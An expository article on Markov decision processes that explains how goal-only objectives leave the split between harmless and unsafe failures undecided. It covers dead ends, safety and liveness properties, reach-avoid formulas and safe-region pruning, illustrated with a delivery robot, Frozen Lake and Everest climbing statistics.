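# Goal-only specifications and unsafe sink states: what a safety requirement changes in synthesised and learned policies

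## Markov decision processes, goals and absorbing states

A goal-only specification is a formal instruction that ranks a system's behaviour only by whether, or how soon, the system reaches a goal. If a robot's only goal is to deliver a parcel, the specification defines success but not which failures are acceptable. The robot could end up back at its base with the parcel still on board, or broken at the foot of a staircase. Planning, program verification and machine learning all bear on how the robot's behaviour changes when a separate requirement rules out the second outcome, and most work on this question starts from the same mathematical model.

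### States, actions, policies and runs

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the system takes action a in state s. For each s and a, these probabilities add up to one. For the delivery robot, a state might record its position, its battery charge and whether the parcel is on board. The actions might include driving forward and taking the lift, and the transition function would include the chance that a wheel slips. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the past matters, for example because a motor has already overheated once, the modeller has to include it in the state.

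A run is a complete history of the system, written as an infinite sequence that alternates between states and the actions taken in them. If the system stops, its last state repeats forever, so finite histories need no separate theory.

A policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state. More generally, a policy assigns a probability to each action, and it may also depend on the time or on the run so far. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) proves that, at the same required level of safety, a policy that depends on both time and state can have a higher probability of reaching the target than every policy that depends on the state alone. In constructed examples, the difference in probability can be made arbitrarily close to one.

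*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial by Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025), gives an example with four states. The system starts in s0 and its goal is s1. Action a1 leads to either s1 or s3, each with probability 0.5, and no action leads out of s3. Action a2 always leads to s2, where every action leads to the goal with some small probability ε and otherwise leaves the system in s2. The policy that picks a1 reaches the goal in half of its runs, while the policy that picks a2 reaches it with probability 1, however small ε is, after an average wait of 1/ε steps.

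### Sink states, dead ends and passing hazards

The state s3 in that example is a sink state, or absorbing state, which the system never leaves once it enters. Formally, a state s is a sink if P(s | s, a) = 1 for every action a. A sink is unsafe if it counts as harm. A well-known example is a hole in *Frozen Lake*, a practice environment in Gymnasium, a widely used software library for learning algorithms. A player crosses a four-by-four grid of ice with four holes. The ice is slippery, so by default a move goes in the intended direction or either perpendicular direction, each with probability 1/3. Moving into a hole ends the game.

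Some sinks are harmless, such as the state of a robot that has returned to its base and closed the job without delivering the parcel. Goal states are usually sinks too. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) defines them so that every action taken in a goal state leaves the system there at zero cost.

A dead end is a broader notion than a sink. Kolobov and colleagues define it as a state from which no policy has a positive probability of reaching the goal. Every sink other than the goal is therefore a dead end, but many dead ends are not sinks. For example, a robot that has dropped its parcel down a lift shaft can no longer deliver it, but can still drive around the building. The definition also doesn't require harm. The paper's examples include an aeroplane that may crash if it flies into a storm, a robot in a building with staircases, and a traveller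 who misses a connecting flight and therefore a concert, losing at most the price of the ticket.

Kolobov and colleagues also distinguish avoidable dead ends from unavoidable ones. Dead ends are avoidable if some policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state. They are unavoidable if every policy has some risk of reaching one, so a planner can only choose among risky policies.

A dead end is a state from which no policy has any chance of reaching the goal. A robot whose policy makes it circle the same corridor for ever will never deliver anything, but the corridor is not a dead end if a different policy might deliver from there. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses a separate term, "dead-end for π", for a state from which a particular policy π has no chance of reaching the goal.

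Some unsafe states are neither sinks nor dead ends. A passing hazard is an unsafe state that the system can leave again and from which it can still reach the goal, such as a loading bay full of forklifts that the robot could cut through on its way. Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* is the standard toy case. A player who steps onto the cliff takes a penalty of 100 and goes back to the start, and from the start the goal is as reachable as before. (Strictly, the cliff is not a state at all in this environment. The player can occupy only 37 positions, none of them on the cliff, so the hazard belongs to the move.)

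Whether an unsafe state is a sink depends partly on the world and partly on the modeller's choice. *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal, 2026) assumes that all unsafe states are sinks because they represent irreversible failures such as collisions. That assumption is reasonable for a collision but would be odd for the loading bay.

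### Safety and liveness

The requirement "never fall down the stairs" is a safety property, while "deliver the parcel" is a liveness property. The terms come from the study of computer programs. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) found that proofs about several processes running at once fell into two types. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. His running example is a buffer with room for a fixed number of messages. It is a safety property that the producer never puts a message into a full buffer and that the consumer never takes one from an empty buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program will terminate if its input is correct. Lamport later described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

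*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) uses the more familiar wording, that a "bad thing" does not happen and a "good thing" does, and defines liveness exactly. It treats a property as the set of infinite sequences of states that satisfy it.

- A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation complies.
- A property is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that complies.

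A finite run can prove that a safety property has been violated, but not a liveness property. Once the robot has fallen down the stairs, "never fall down the stairs" is false of that run whatever happens next. But a robot that has wandered for nine hours may still deliver in the tenth, so no finite observation can refute "eventually deliver". Adding a deadline makes the requirement a safety property in the formal sense, because once an hour has passed without a delivery, nothing the robot does later can satisfy "deliver within an hour".

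A robot lying broken at the foot of the stairs will never deliver its parcel, but only someone who knows the transition function can conclude this from the finite run so far. Alpern and Schneider's definition ranges over all sequences of states, including those that the robot's mechanics make impossible, and in one of these the next state is "parcel delivered". The failure is final because the broken state is a sink in the MDP. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) relies on this in the case of a robot that heads for a recharge station past dangerous terrain. If every run is certain to end either at the target or in an unrecoverable error state, such as an empty battery, then a finite part of the run is enough to tell success from failure.

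Safety and liveness also require different proofs. To prove safety, one shows that some condition holds at the start and that no step can break it. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall forever. Subramanian and colleagues combine the two in a "certificate", a function that assigns a number to each state, in a setting where actions have no random outcomes. The number is negative at every unsafe state. Along a run that complies, it stays at zero or above and drops by more than some fixed amount at each step until the goal. If the number starts at 10 and drops by more than 0.5 per step, the run must reach the goal within 20 steps without entering an unsafe state.

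Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and one of their examples has the form "E2 eventually happens, and only E1 happens before it". The delivery robot's task has this form, with "no unsafe state" as E1 and "parcel delivered" as E2.

"Safety" in this formal sense covers more than avoiding harm. For example, handling requests in order of arrival is a safety property of a server. A safety requirement, by contrast, means that the system must never enter certain harmful states, or that its probability of entering them must not exceed a stated limit. The probabilistic version applies to the policy as a whole, so no single run can refute it, just as one fall does not show that the chance of a fall was above 1%.

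### Eventually, always, until

Linear temporal logic is a notation for properties of runs. Three of its operators are enough for most of what follows.

- F p, "eventually p": p holds at some step of the run, now or later.
- G p, "always p": p holds at every step.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A goal-only specification is then

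F goal

and a reach-avoid specification, which asks the system to reach the goal and to enter no unsafe state before that, is

¬unsafe U goal.

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses the second formula in this form, with the label "Avoid" for the unsafe states. Jothimurugan and colleagues write a warehouse robot's task as F g ∧ G ¬o, where g is the target location and o an obstacle. This is stricter than the until formula because it also rules out hitting a shelf on the way home after delivering the box.

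In the common case where every unsafe state is a sink and no goal state is unsafe, the goal-only formula and the until formula are true of exactly the same runs, because a run that enters an unsafe state never reaches the goal. A safety requirement adds something in such a model only if it directly concerns the failed runs, for instance through G ¬unsafe or a limit on the probability of F unsafe.

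A formula is true or false of a single run, while a policy has a probability of producing a run that satisfies the formula. In the four-state example, the probability of F s1 is 0.5 under the policy that picks a1 and 1 under the policy that picks a2.

### A known model, or samples

How to find a good policy depends on whether the transition function is available. If it is, the policy can be synthesised, which means computed from the model and the specification without moving the robot. A standard method for F goal, value iteration, gives each state a provisional score of 1 if it is a goal and 0 otherwise. It then repeatedly sweeps through the other states and replaces each score with the best expected score of the next state that any action offers. In the four-state example, the score of s3 stays at 0. The score of the waiting state s2 is ε after one sweep and 1 − (1 − ε)² after two, and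 it approaches 1 with further sweeps. The starting state first gets 0.5 through a1, but a2 becomes the better choice once the score of s2 has risen above 0.5.

Reinforcement learning is used when the transition function is unknown. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe the usual set-up, in which the learning algorithm can call two functions on a simulator or the real machine. One resets the system to a starting state, and the other carries out an action and returns the resulting state. A learner that tries a1 in s0 many times will find that about half of the attempts end in s1. From such samples it estimates, explicitly or implicitly, the transition probabilities that a planner would get from the model.

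The divide depends on what is known about the model and is independent of the choice of specification. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications*, for example, treats the until formula with unknown transition probabilities. Its algorithm is given only a lower bound on how small a transition probability can be.

Most reinforcement learning, however, uses a reward instead of a formula. The designer assigns a number to each state and action, and the learner looks for a policy whose runs collect as much reward as possible. In *Frozen Lake* the default reward is 1 for the goal and 0 for everything else, including holes. In *Cliff Walking* it is −1 for each ordinary step and −100 for a step onto the cliff.

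The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as an immediate one. In the draft textbook chapter *Reinforcement learning*, which uses the same discount factor, a penguin earns a reward of 1 for landing on a fish, and its return rises as it gets nearer to the fish.

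Discounting makes an infinite sum of rewards finite, but it also favours policies that collect reward sooner. Jothimurugan and colleagues show this with the four-state example and a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal. The policy that picks a1 has an expected return of γ/(2(1 − γ)), which is 4.5 for γ = 0.9. The policy that picks a2 has an expected return of εγ²/((1 − γ)(1 − γ + εγ)). For the same γ, this is about 7.4 when ε = 0.5, so a2 gives the higher return. When ε = 0.05 it is only about 2.8, so a1 gives the higher return, even though it sends half of its runs into the sink and a2 still reaches the goal with probability 1. The two policies tie at ε = (1 − γ)/γ, which is 1/9 for γ = 0.9 and 1/99 for γ = 0.99.

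## What a goal-only objective leaves undecided

Suppose the delivery robot can take three routes, and every run ends in one of three sinks: the robot has delivered the parcel, returned to base with it, or crashed. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Route | Goal | Return to base | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Careful | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Careless | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |

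A planner that maximises the probability of F goal takes the fast route. If construction work closes that route, the careful route, the careless route and a coin toss between them are all equally good under this objective, even though in 1,000 deliveries the careless route would cause about 100 crashes and the careful route none.

The tie appears in value iteration, which gives both the base and the crash a starting score of 0. No action leads out of either, so both scores stay at 0 in every sweep. The careful and careless routes therefore both score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The program's choice between them depends on something like the order in which the programmer listed the actions.

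A goal-only objective limits the risk of a crash, because a policy that reaches the goal with probability p crashes with probability at most 1 − p. A robot that delivers its parcel in 999 of 1,000 runs, for example, crashes in at most one. If some policy is certain to deliver, maximising the goal probability also rules out a crash. But where every policy sometimes fails, the objective doesn't determine how the remaining 1 − p divides between harmless and unsafe sinks.

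### Why joining the two demands changes nothing here

Combining both demands into one formula, "reach the goal while avoiding the crash", and maximising its probability has no effect in the three-route model.

A run that enters an unsafe sink never reaches the goal, so ¬crash U goal is true of exactly the same runs as F goal. The goal is also a sink, so a run that reaches it cannot crash later, and the stricter formula F goal ∧ G ¬crash is true of the same runs too. All three formulas therefore have the same probability under every policy, including policies that randomise or depend on the history.

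In the example, the joined formula has probability 0.95 on the fast route and 0.90 on each of the other two, the same values as in the table's goal column. The planner therefore still takes the fast route, and without it the other two still tie. The probabilities are unchanged because "while avoiding the crash" excludes only runs that already fail to reach the goal. This is easy to miss because the joined formula reads like a safety requirement.

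The probability of F crash by itself does separate the routes, at 0.05, 0 and 0.10. It can't be computed from the goal probability, because the careful and careless routes have the same goal probability but different crash probabilities. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) treats two objectives. A reachability objective is to maximise the probability of reaching a particular state, and a safety objective is to maximise the probability of avoiding one. Here the reachability objective selects the fast route when the goal is the state to reach, and the safety objective selects the careful route when the crash is the state to avoid.

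A safety objective alone also leaves a choice undecided. A robot that never leaves its base never crashes, so it scores the same as one that takes the careful route. To get parcels delivered without crashes, the designer needs the probabilities of delivery and of a crash, and a rule for weighing them, such as a limit on the chance of a crash.

### Where the joined formula does change the ranking

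The proof assumes that the crash is a sink, which rules out harm before the goal, and that the goal is a sink, which rules out harm afterwards. If either assumption fails, the joined formula can rank policies differently from F goal.

The first assumption fails when an agent can pass through a hazard and still reach the goal. A robot that cuts through the loading bay and then delivers its parcel satisfies F goal but not ¬unsafe U goal. The same is possible in *Cliff Walking*. According to EnvPool's *toy text*, a guide to simple practice environments, an episode ends only when the player reaches the goal, so a player who falls ten times and then arrives satisfies F goal, as does one who never falls. The joined formula distinguishes the two players, and in a model with such hazards it can rank two routes in the opposite order from F goal.

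The second assumption fails if the system can become unsafe after reaching the goal, as when the robot delivers its parcel and then falls down the stairs on the way home. Such a run satisfies the until formula but violates the stricter formula, F goal ∧ G ¬unsafe.

Mountaineers can reach a summit and die on the way down. In *Mountaineers on Mount Everest*, Huey, Carroll and colleagues (2020) distinguish "success", reaching the summit, from "complete success", reaching the summit and returning to base camp alive. For men on their first attempt in 2006–2019, the rates were 64.4% and 63.9%. The difference is small, but 61.7% of all deaths among recent climbers came after they had reached the summit. A planner whose model makes the summit an absorbing goal would count all the climbers who died after reaching it as successes.

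The modeller can fix this by changing the goal to "back at base camp after reaching the summit". Death on the descent then counts as a failure, and the run can again stop safely at the goal. But the conditions of the proof also hold again. Dying on the descent and turning back below the summit both miss the goal, so a goal-only objective gives them the same score.

### Three ways to plan with dead ends

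In planning research, dead ends became a problem because algorithms for finding the lowest-cost way to a goal broke down when some states had no way to reach it. In the standard formulation, the stochastic shortest path problem, each action has a cost and the planner minimises the expected total cost of reaching the goal. The theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. If a robot can get stuck and every further step has a positive cost, a stuck run has infinite total cost, and any policy with a positive chance of such a run has infinite expected cost.

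Kolobov and colleagues replace that assumption with three weaker ones, each of which defines a class of problems.

In the first class, the dead ends are avoidable from a known starting state. Minimising expected cost still works, because any policy that risks a dead end has infinite expected cost and a policy that avoids them all does not. Ordinary value iteration over all states doesn't converge, since the cost of each dead end keeps growing. Algorithms that search outwards from the starting state can still find the best policy, because their cost estimates for dead ends soon grow so high that they stop exploring them. If every unsafe state is a sink, a goal-only objective is harmless in this class, because the best policy never enters one.

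In the second class, dead ends may be unavoidable, but failure has a finite price D. This is the case of the traveller who may miss a concert and lose the price of the ticket. The simplest version charges D when the system enters a dead end and then stops. Kolobov and colleagues found an oddity in it. Take a state s with a single action that costs ε(D + 1) and leads to the goal with probability ε and to a dead end otherwise. Its expected cost is

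ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε.

With D = 100 and ε = 0.01, for example, the action costs 1.01 and the expected penalty is 99, for a total of 100.01. So a state from which the goal is still possible costs more than one from which it is impossible. Choosing a larger D doesn't rule this out, because one can construct such a state for every D, with an action cost that grows with D.

Their repair is to let the system give up. Whenever the expected cost of continuing is D or more, the system pays D and stops, so no state can cost more than D:

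J(s) = min{ D, min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ] }.

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s, C(s, a) is the cost of action a, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The effect is the same as giving every state an extra action that costs D and always leads to the goal. This makes the problem an ordinary shortest path problem again, which existing algorithms can solve.

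Giving up makes sense for the traveller, who can stay at home, and less sense for a robot already falling down a staircase, but the penalty is D in both cases. If driving costs the same amount c on each of the three routes, the expected cost is c + 0.05D on the fast route and c + 0.10D on each of the other two, because a return to base counts as a dead end just as a crash does. No value of D can therefore separate the careful route from the careless one, and a larger D only strengthens the preference for the fast route. To favour the careful route, the penalty would have to apply only to crashes.

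A large dead-end penalty D does raise the probability of reaching the goal. Kolobov and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. One costs 1 and leads to the goal or a dead end with equal probability, and the other costs 3 and always leads to the goal. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may return a policy that fails half the time. The risky action has the lower expected cost when D is below 4 and the higher one when D is above 4. They prove that every problem has a threshold for D above which the best policies are the same as under an infinite penalty. They knew of no principled way to find this threshold in advance, but a penalty of 500 was large enough in all 21 of their benchmark problems.

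In the third class, the penalty for reaching a dead end is infinite. If every policy risks a dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. Kolobov and colleagues therefore rank policies first by their probability of reaching the goal, and break ties by the average cost of the runs that reach it.

Their algorithm first finds P*(s), the highest probability of reaching the goal from each state s, and discards every action that cannot achieve it. It then multiplies each remaining transition probability by P*(s′)/P*(s) to get the probability of that transition given that the run reaches the goal. Dead ends have P* = 0, so this removes them and leaves a shortest path problem that the usual methods can solve.

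This tie-break can make the algorithm choose a careless route over a careful one. Suppose a successful delivery takes 12 minutes on the careful route and 10 on the careless one. The two routes have the same goal probability, so the algorithm compares their times and chooses the careless route. Crashes do not affect the result because the second stage includes only successful runs.

*Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) proposed the same criterion in the same year, and its example shows a good reason for leaving out the failed runs. Two policies reach the goal with probability 0.95 and a third with probability 0.05. One move towards the dead end has a negative cost, in effect a reward, so the third policy has an expected cost of −0.9, compared with 1.1 for the better of the other two. Minimising expected cost therefore selects the policy that fails 95%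 of the time. Ranking by goal probability first prevents this. But "safest" in the title means only "most likely to reach the goal". The policy chosen this way still ends in the dead end in 5% of runs, and the calculation would be the same whether that dead end were a crash or a return to base.

Counting the cost of failed runs does not necessarily help either. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes a variant that also puts goal probability first but includes the costs of a failed run up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable. Nothing after a crash is counted. Suppose both routes succeed 90% of the time and successful deliveries take 10 minutes. If the careful robot abandons a failed delivery after 8 minutes and the careless robot crashes after 3, the expected times are 9.8 minutes for the careful route and 9.3 for the careless one. The careless route ranks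 better because its failed runs end sooner.

### Everest, if climbers can turn back

Kolobov and colleagues motivate the infinite penalty with the example of climbing Mount Everest. They argue that climbers place infinite value on their own lives, so a climber's first aim should be to maximise the probability of reaching the summit. They equate this with minimising "the chance of getting into a lethal accident".

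The two aims coincide if a climb can end only at the summit or in death, but climbers can also turn back. Once an expedition has flown home, its members can no longer reach the summit on that trip, so by the paper's definition they are in a dead end, although they are alive. Maximising the probability of reaching the summit minimises the sum of the probabilities of dying on the way up and of returning safely without reaching the top, but it doesn't determine how large either probability is.

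Climbers who miss the summit of Everest survive far more often than they die. Huey and colleagues analysed first attempts made in spring on the usual commercial routes, excluding 2014 and 2015, when disasters closed the mountain. Of the 3,408 climbers in their sample for 2006–2019, about 65% reached the summit and 1.0% died. Most of the deaths came after the summit, so only about 0.4% of all climbers died without having reached it. About 35% failed to reach the summit, and roughly 99% of them survived.

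The rates of missing the summit and of dying on Everest have also changed by different amounts. Between 1990–2005 and 2006–2019, the share of climbers who missed the summit fell from about 67% to about 35%, while the death rate fell only from 1.6% to 1.0%. Climbers with earlier experience in Nepal reached the summit more often than those without it (67.6% against 61.5%), but Huey and colleagues found no relation between experience and death. These figures are observational, and people who failed on a lower peak may never have attempted Everest, so the figures don't show what experience causes. They do show that the probability of success can differ between groups whose risk of death is much the same.

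Among climbers who reached their goal, the summit, 10.5% of those over 59 died on the way down, compared with 1.1% of younger climbers.

Suppose a policy of pressing on in doubtful weather gives a climber a 70% chance of reaching the summit and a 3% chance of death, while a policy of turning back in such weather gives 60% and 0.5%. A planner that maximises the chance of reaching the summit presses on, even though the risk of death is six times as high. Someone who treated death as infinitely bad would prefer turning back to pressing on, but would prefer staying at home to either, since it carries none of the mountain's risk.

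The number 1 − P*(s) is the smallest probability, under any policy, of not reaching the goal from s. The paper also describes it as the smallest probability of running into a dead end, but staying put undermines this reading too. If the model has no end of season, a climber who waits at base camp forever never enters a dead end, because the summit remains reachable. The probability of a dead end under that policy is 0, however small P* is.

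None of this affects the theorems of Kolobov and colleagues, which concern goal probability and cost, but interpreting them in terms of accidents requires the further assumption that every dead end is lethal. The same ambiguity recurs in later work. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* introduces dead ends "to handle failure events", but there too a dead end is simply a state from which the goal cannot be reached.

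### Why Frozen Lake hides the problem

In some test problems the assumption is nearly true. A game of *Frozen Lake* ends at the goal or in a hole, unless Gymnasium stops it first, which it does after 100 moves on the four-by-four map. The holes are the only dead ends on that map, so without the time limit, a policy that maximises the probability of reaching the goal ends at the goal or in a hole with probability 1. Its probability of falling is therefore one minus its probability of success.

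A learner that receives only the default reward will therefore tend to fall less often as it gets better at reaching the goal. An experimenter who counts falls would see safety improve without any safety requirement. This improvement depends on the map having no harmless place to end up.

Even when a policy is synthesised from a known model, a goal-only objective can leave the number of steps to the target undecided. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) compares two strategies on randomly generated frozen lakes. One comes from Storm, a program that computes optimal policies for MDPs, set to maximise the probability of reaching the target. The other reaches the target with the same probability and, among all strategies that do so, takes the fewest steps on average in its successful runs. On one layout, the target was five steps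 from the start and the best achievable probability of reaching it was 0.91. Storm's strategy took 149,357.57 steps on average in its successful runs, and the other took 12.89.

Storm's result was correct because the objective didn't mention time. Both strategies reach the target with probability 0.91 and fall into a hole with probability 0.09. The objective doesn't determine the number of steps, and it determines the risk of falling only because every run that misses the target ends in a hole. On the careful and careless routes, it would leave the risk of a crash undetermined too.

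The gap does appear in *Frozen Lake* among bad policies. On the slippery four-by-four map, a player who always chooses "up" can move only up, left or right. The top row has no holes, so this player slides along it until time runs out and never falls in. A player who always chooses "left" can move only left, up or down, and so stays in the first column, which has a hole at the bottom. This player falls in after 18 moves on average, and within the time limit in more than 99% of games. Both players have a return of 0.

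To make the gap appear among the top-ranked policies as well, a tester could add a square where the player can leave the ice unharmed. With the default rewards, leaving would earn 0, the same as falling into a hole, and an experiment could then check whether a learner fails by leaving or by falling. Gymnasium also lets users set the reward for a hole separately. If that reward is −1, always choosing "left" has an expected return close to −1, while always choosing "up" still has an expected return of 0. The size of the penalty needed to change the best policy depends on the probabilities of the alternatives.

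## Adding the safety requirement when the model is known

A planner that knows the transition function can add a safety requirement in two ways. It can count every run that breaks the requirement as a failure, even if the run later reaches the goal. Or it can delete every action that could break the requirement and plan for the goal with the remaining actions. In the three-route example, counting violations as failures changes nothing, while deleting the risky actions leaves only the careful route.

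### Turning a violation into a sink

To count violations as failures, the planner needs a record of whether the run has already broken the requirement. A finite automaton, which is a machine with finitely many states, can keep that record. It reads the run step by step as labels, such as "loading bay", that the modeller attaches to the states of the MDP. For the requirement "never enter the loading bay", it needs only two states, "no violation yet" and "violated". It moves to "violated" when it reads the label "loading bay" and stays there whatever it reads next. A state that records a violation and has no way out is called a trap state.

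The trap has no way out because a safety violation cannot be undone. *Canonical Representations of k-Safety Hyperproperties* (2020) calls the finite beginning of a run a bad prefix if it already guarantees a violation, and every extension of a bad prefix is also a bad prefix. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses this to show that once an automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes has accepted one, it keeps accepting for the rest of the run.

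The planner then runs the MDP and the automaton side by side, in a model called their product. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q) of an MDP state s and an automaton state q. If action a leads from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), it leads from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the same probability, where q′ is the automaton's state after reading the label of s′. Because the automaton is deterministic, it doesn't change the probability of any path, as *RECREG* points out. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) uses a one-to-one match between the policies of the original model and those of the product to turn safety questions into questions about reaching certain pairs.

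A robot that has cut through the loading bay can still drive on to the customer, in the product as in the original model. But every pair it visits from then on contains "violated", and the planner counts a delivery as a success only if the pair contains "no violation yet". For planning, the violated pairs therefore act as a single sink, even though the robot could pass through the hazard in the original model.

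An automaton can also express requirements that no list of forbidden states can. Suppose the robot may spend at most one step in the loading bay. The automaton then needs three states, and a building with 1,000 states gives a product with 3,000 pairs. In the same corridor, the best action may depend on whether the robot has already used its one step in the bay.

If the requirement is only a list of forbidden states, the planner does not need the automaton. Ávila and Junca (2019), in *On reachability of Markov chains*, change the transition function so that the system cannot leave a goal state or an unsafe state. They prove that, under every policy, the probability of reaching the goal in the changed model equals the probability of reaching it before any unsafe state in the original model.

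### One boundary condition

Let V(s) be the highest probability, under any policy, of reaching the goal from s without entering an unsafe state first. It satisfies three equations:

V(s) = 1 if s is a goal state,

V(s) = 0 if s is unsafe,

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) otherwise.

These equations can have more than one solution. For example, if the robot never leaves the base, the equation for the base is V(base) = V(base), which any number satisfies. The right solution is the smallest one, and value iteration finds it by starting from 0 everywhere except at the goal.

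Removing the second line gives the equations for F goal, so the safety requirement adds only one boundary condition, V = 0 at the unsafe states. An unsafe sink has the value 0 with or without that condition, which is why the joined formula ranked the three routes just as F goal did.

The boundary condition does matter for passing hazards. Suppose route A meets a hazard h with probability 0.2 but always arrives, while route B arrives with probability 0.9 and otherwise stops harmlessly. The values of the two routes are

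A: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × V(h),

B: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

Under the goal-only objective, V(h) is 1 because the robot always gets from the hazard to the goal. Route A therefore scores 1.0, which is higher than route B's score. Under the reach-avoid objective, V(h) is 0, so route A scores only 0.8 and route B scores higher.

The reach-avoid objective counts a run through the hazard as a failure, but no worse than a harmless stop, so it does not ban the hazard. If route B reached the goal in only 75% of runs, the optimal policy would take route A, which has a 20% chance of meeting the hazard but reaches the goal safely in the other 80% of runs.

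Under this objective, every action has the value 0 after the first violation, so a policy that leaves the loading bay at once scores the same as one that drives straight into the next hazard. Ávila and Junca found similar behaviour in a related problem, in which an object crosses a windy grid and the planner limits its probability of ever hitting an obstacle. The optimal policy steers around the obstacles until the first hit, then no longer avoids them because further hits don't count.

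### Deleting the actions that could lead to harm

To rule out unsafe states altogether, the planner computes a safe region. This is the largest set of states, none of them unsafe, in which every state has some action that keeps all its possible successors inside the set. Bloem, Egly and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications*, give the textbook algorithm for circuits that must never raise an error signal, whatever inputs arrive. In their setting the input comes first and the circuit responds to it, whereas a robot has to choose its action before it knows the outcome. For an MDP, the algorithm becomes:

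1. Start with all states that are not unsafe.
2. Remove every state in which each action has some chance of leading outside the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.
4. In the states that remain, delete every action that could lead outside the set.

Step 3 is necessary because a state is unsafe if every action there could lead to another unsafe state. Suppose a polished ramp ends at a staircase, and the robot may slide down the stairs whatever it does on the ramp. The first round removes the ramp from the set. The second removes a conveyor belt that carries the robot onto the ramp, although nothing can go wrong on the belt itself. The hall in front of the belt stays in the set because the robot can turn back there, but the action "get on the belt" is no longer allowed.

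A policy has zero probability of entering an unsafe state exactly when it starts in the safe region and only ever takes actions that survive step 4. Maximising the goal probability over those actions therefore gives the best of all the policies that never enter an unsafe state. (Designers also use safe regions to block dangerous actions while a system is still learning.)

In the three-route example, the fast and careless routes can both end in a crash, so the planner deletes them. This leaves the careful route, which reaches the goal with probability 0.90. Compared with the fast route, it makes about 50 fewer deliveries and has about 50 fewer crashes per 1,000 attempts. Ties no longer put safety at risk, because every remaining failure is harmless.

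Pruning also deletes route A, however rarely route B leads to the goal. Under the reach-avoid objective, the policy switches to route A once route B's chance of reaching the goal falls below 0.8.

### When no safe policy exists

If the starting state drops out of the set, no policy is certain to avoid the unsafe states. The specification is then unrealisable, and the algorithm that Bloem and colleagues describe stops and reports this.

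Suppose the careful route is closed and the robot has to set off. Only the fast and careless routes remain, and both can end in a crash, so the planner removes the starting state in the first round. This result shows that the risk cannot be zero, but it doesn't show how the two routes compare, even though the robot crashes twice as often on one as on the other.

One remedy is to change the model, for instance by letting the robot turn down the job. This makes the requirement realisable, but the only safe policy then never delivers anything. A designer therefore has to check both that a safe policy exists and that a safe policy can reach the goal.

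Another remedy is to allow some risk. For each starting cell of a 100-by-20 grid, Ávila and Junca computed whether any policy could keep the probability of hitting an obstacle within a given limit. As they raised the limit, more cells had such a policy.

### Why "never" depends only on what is possible

The pruning algorithm uses the transition probabilities only to check which of them are zero. This is enough because any possible path to an unsafe state has finitely many steps, so its probability is a product of finitely many positive numbers, which is positive. So a policy has zero probability of reaching an unsafe state exactly when it leaves no possible path to one.

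*The Complexity of Graph-Based Reductions for Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses the same abstraction. It replaces an MDP with a game on a graph, in which an opponent called Nature picks the outcome of each action from those with positive probability. All MDPs with the same possible transitions share the same game. Cutting the fast route's crash probability from 5% to one in a million would not change the game, so the planner would still delete the route.

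Answers of this kind can therefore remain correct even when the estimated probabilities are wrong. *Qualitative Logics and Equivalences for Probabilistic Systems* (2009) notes that questions about whether a probability is 0 or 1 have more robust answers than questions about its exact value. If the modeller estimates the fast route's crash probability at 5% when it is really 8%, the planner still deletes the right actions. The careful route's goal probability of 0.90, however, is only as accurate as the estimates used to calculate it.

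This approach, however, depends strongly on the list of possible transitions. If the modeller overlooks a wet floor on the careful route, the planner will keep an action that can cause a crash. If a cautious modeller instead adds a one-in-a-billion chance of a crash to every action the robot can take at the start, the requirement becomes unrealisable from the starting state.

### Deciding safety in large models

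On an explicit graph, the time needed to decide whether a safe policy exists grows only linearly with the size of the graph. But modellers usually describe a system by its variables, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, Schmalz and Jain (2026) look for methods that can handle this growth. Their models list the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities.

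A tester can check a policy learned by a neural network for faults. A state is safe if some policy is guaranteed to avoid all failure states from there, and a fault is an action of the learned policy that can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. To find faults, the tester has to decide repeatedly whether a state is safe.

Schmalz and Jain write this as a value equation without probabilities:

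V(s) = 1 if s is a failure state,

V(s) = min over a of max over s′ of V(s′) otherwise.

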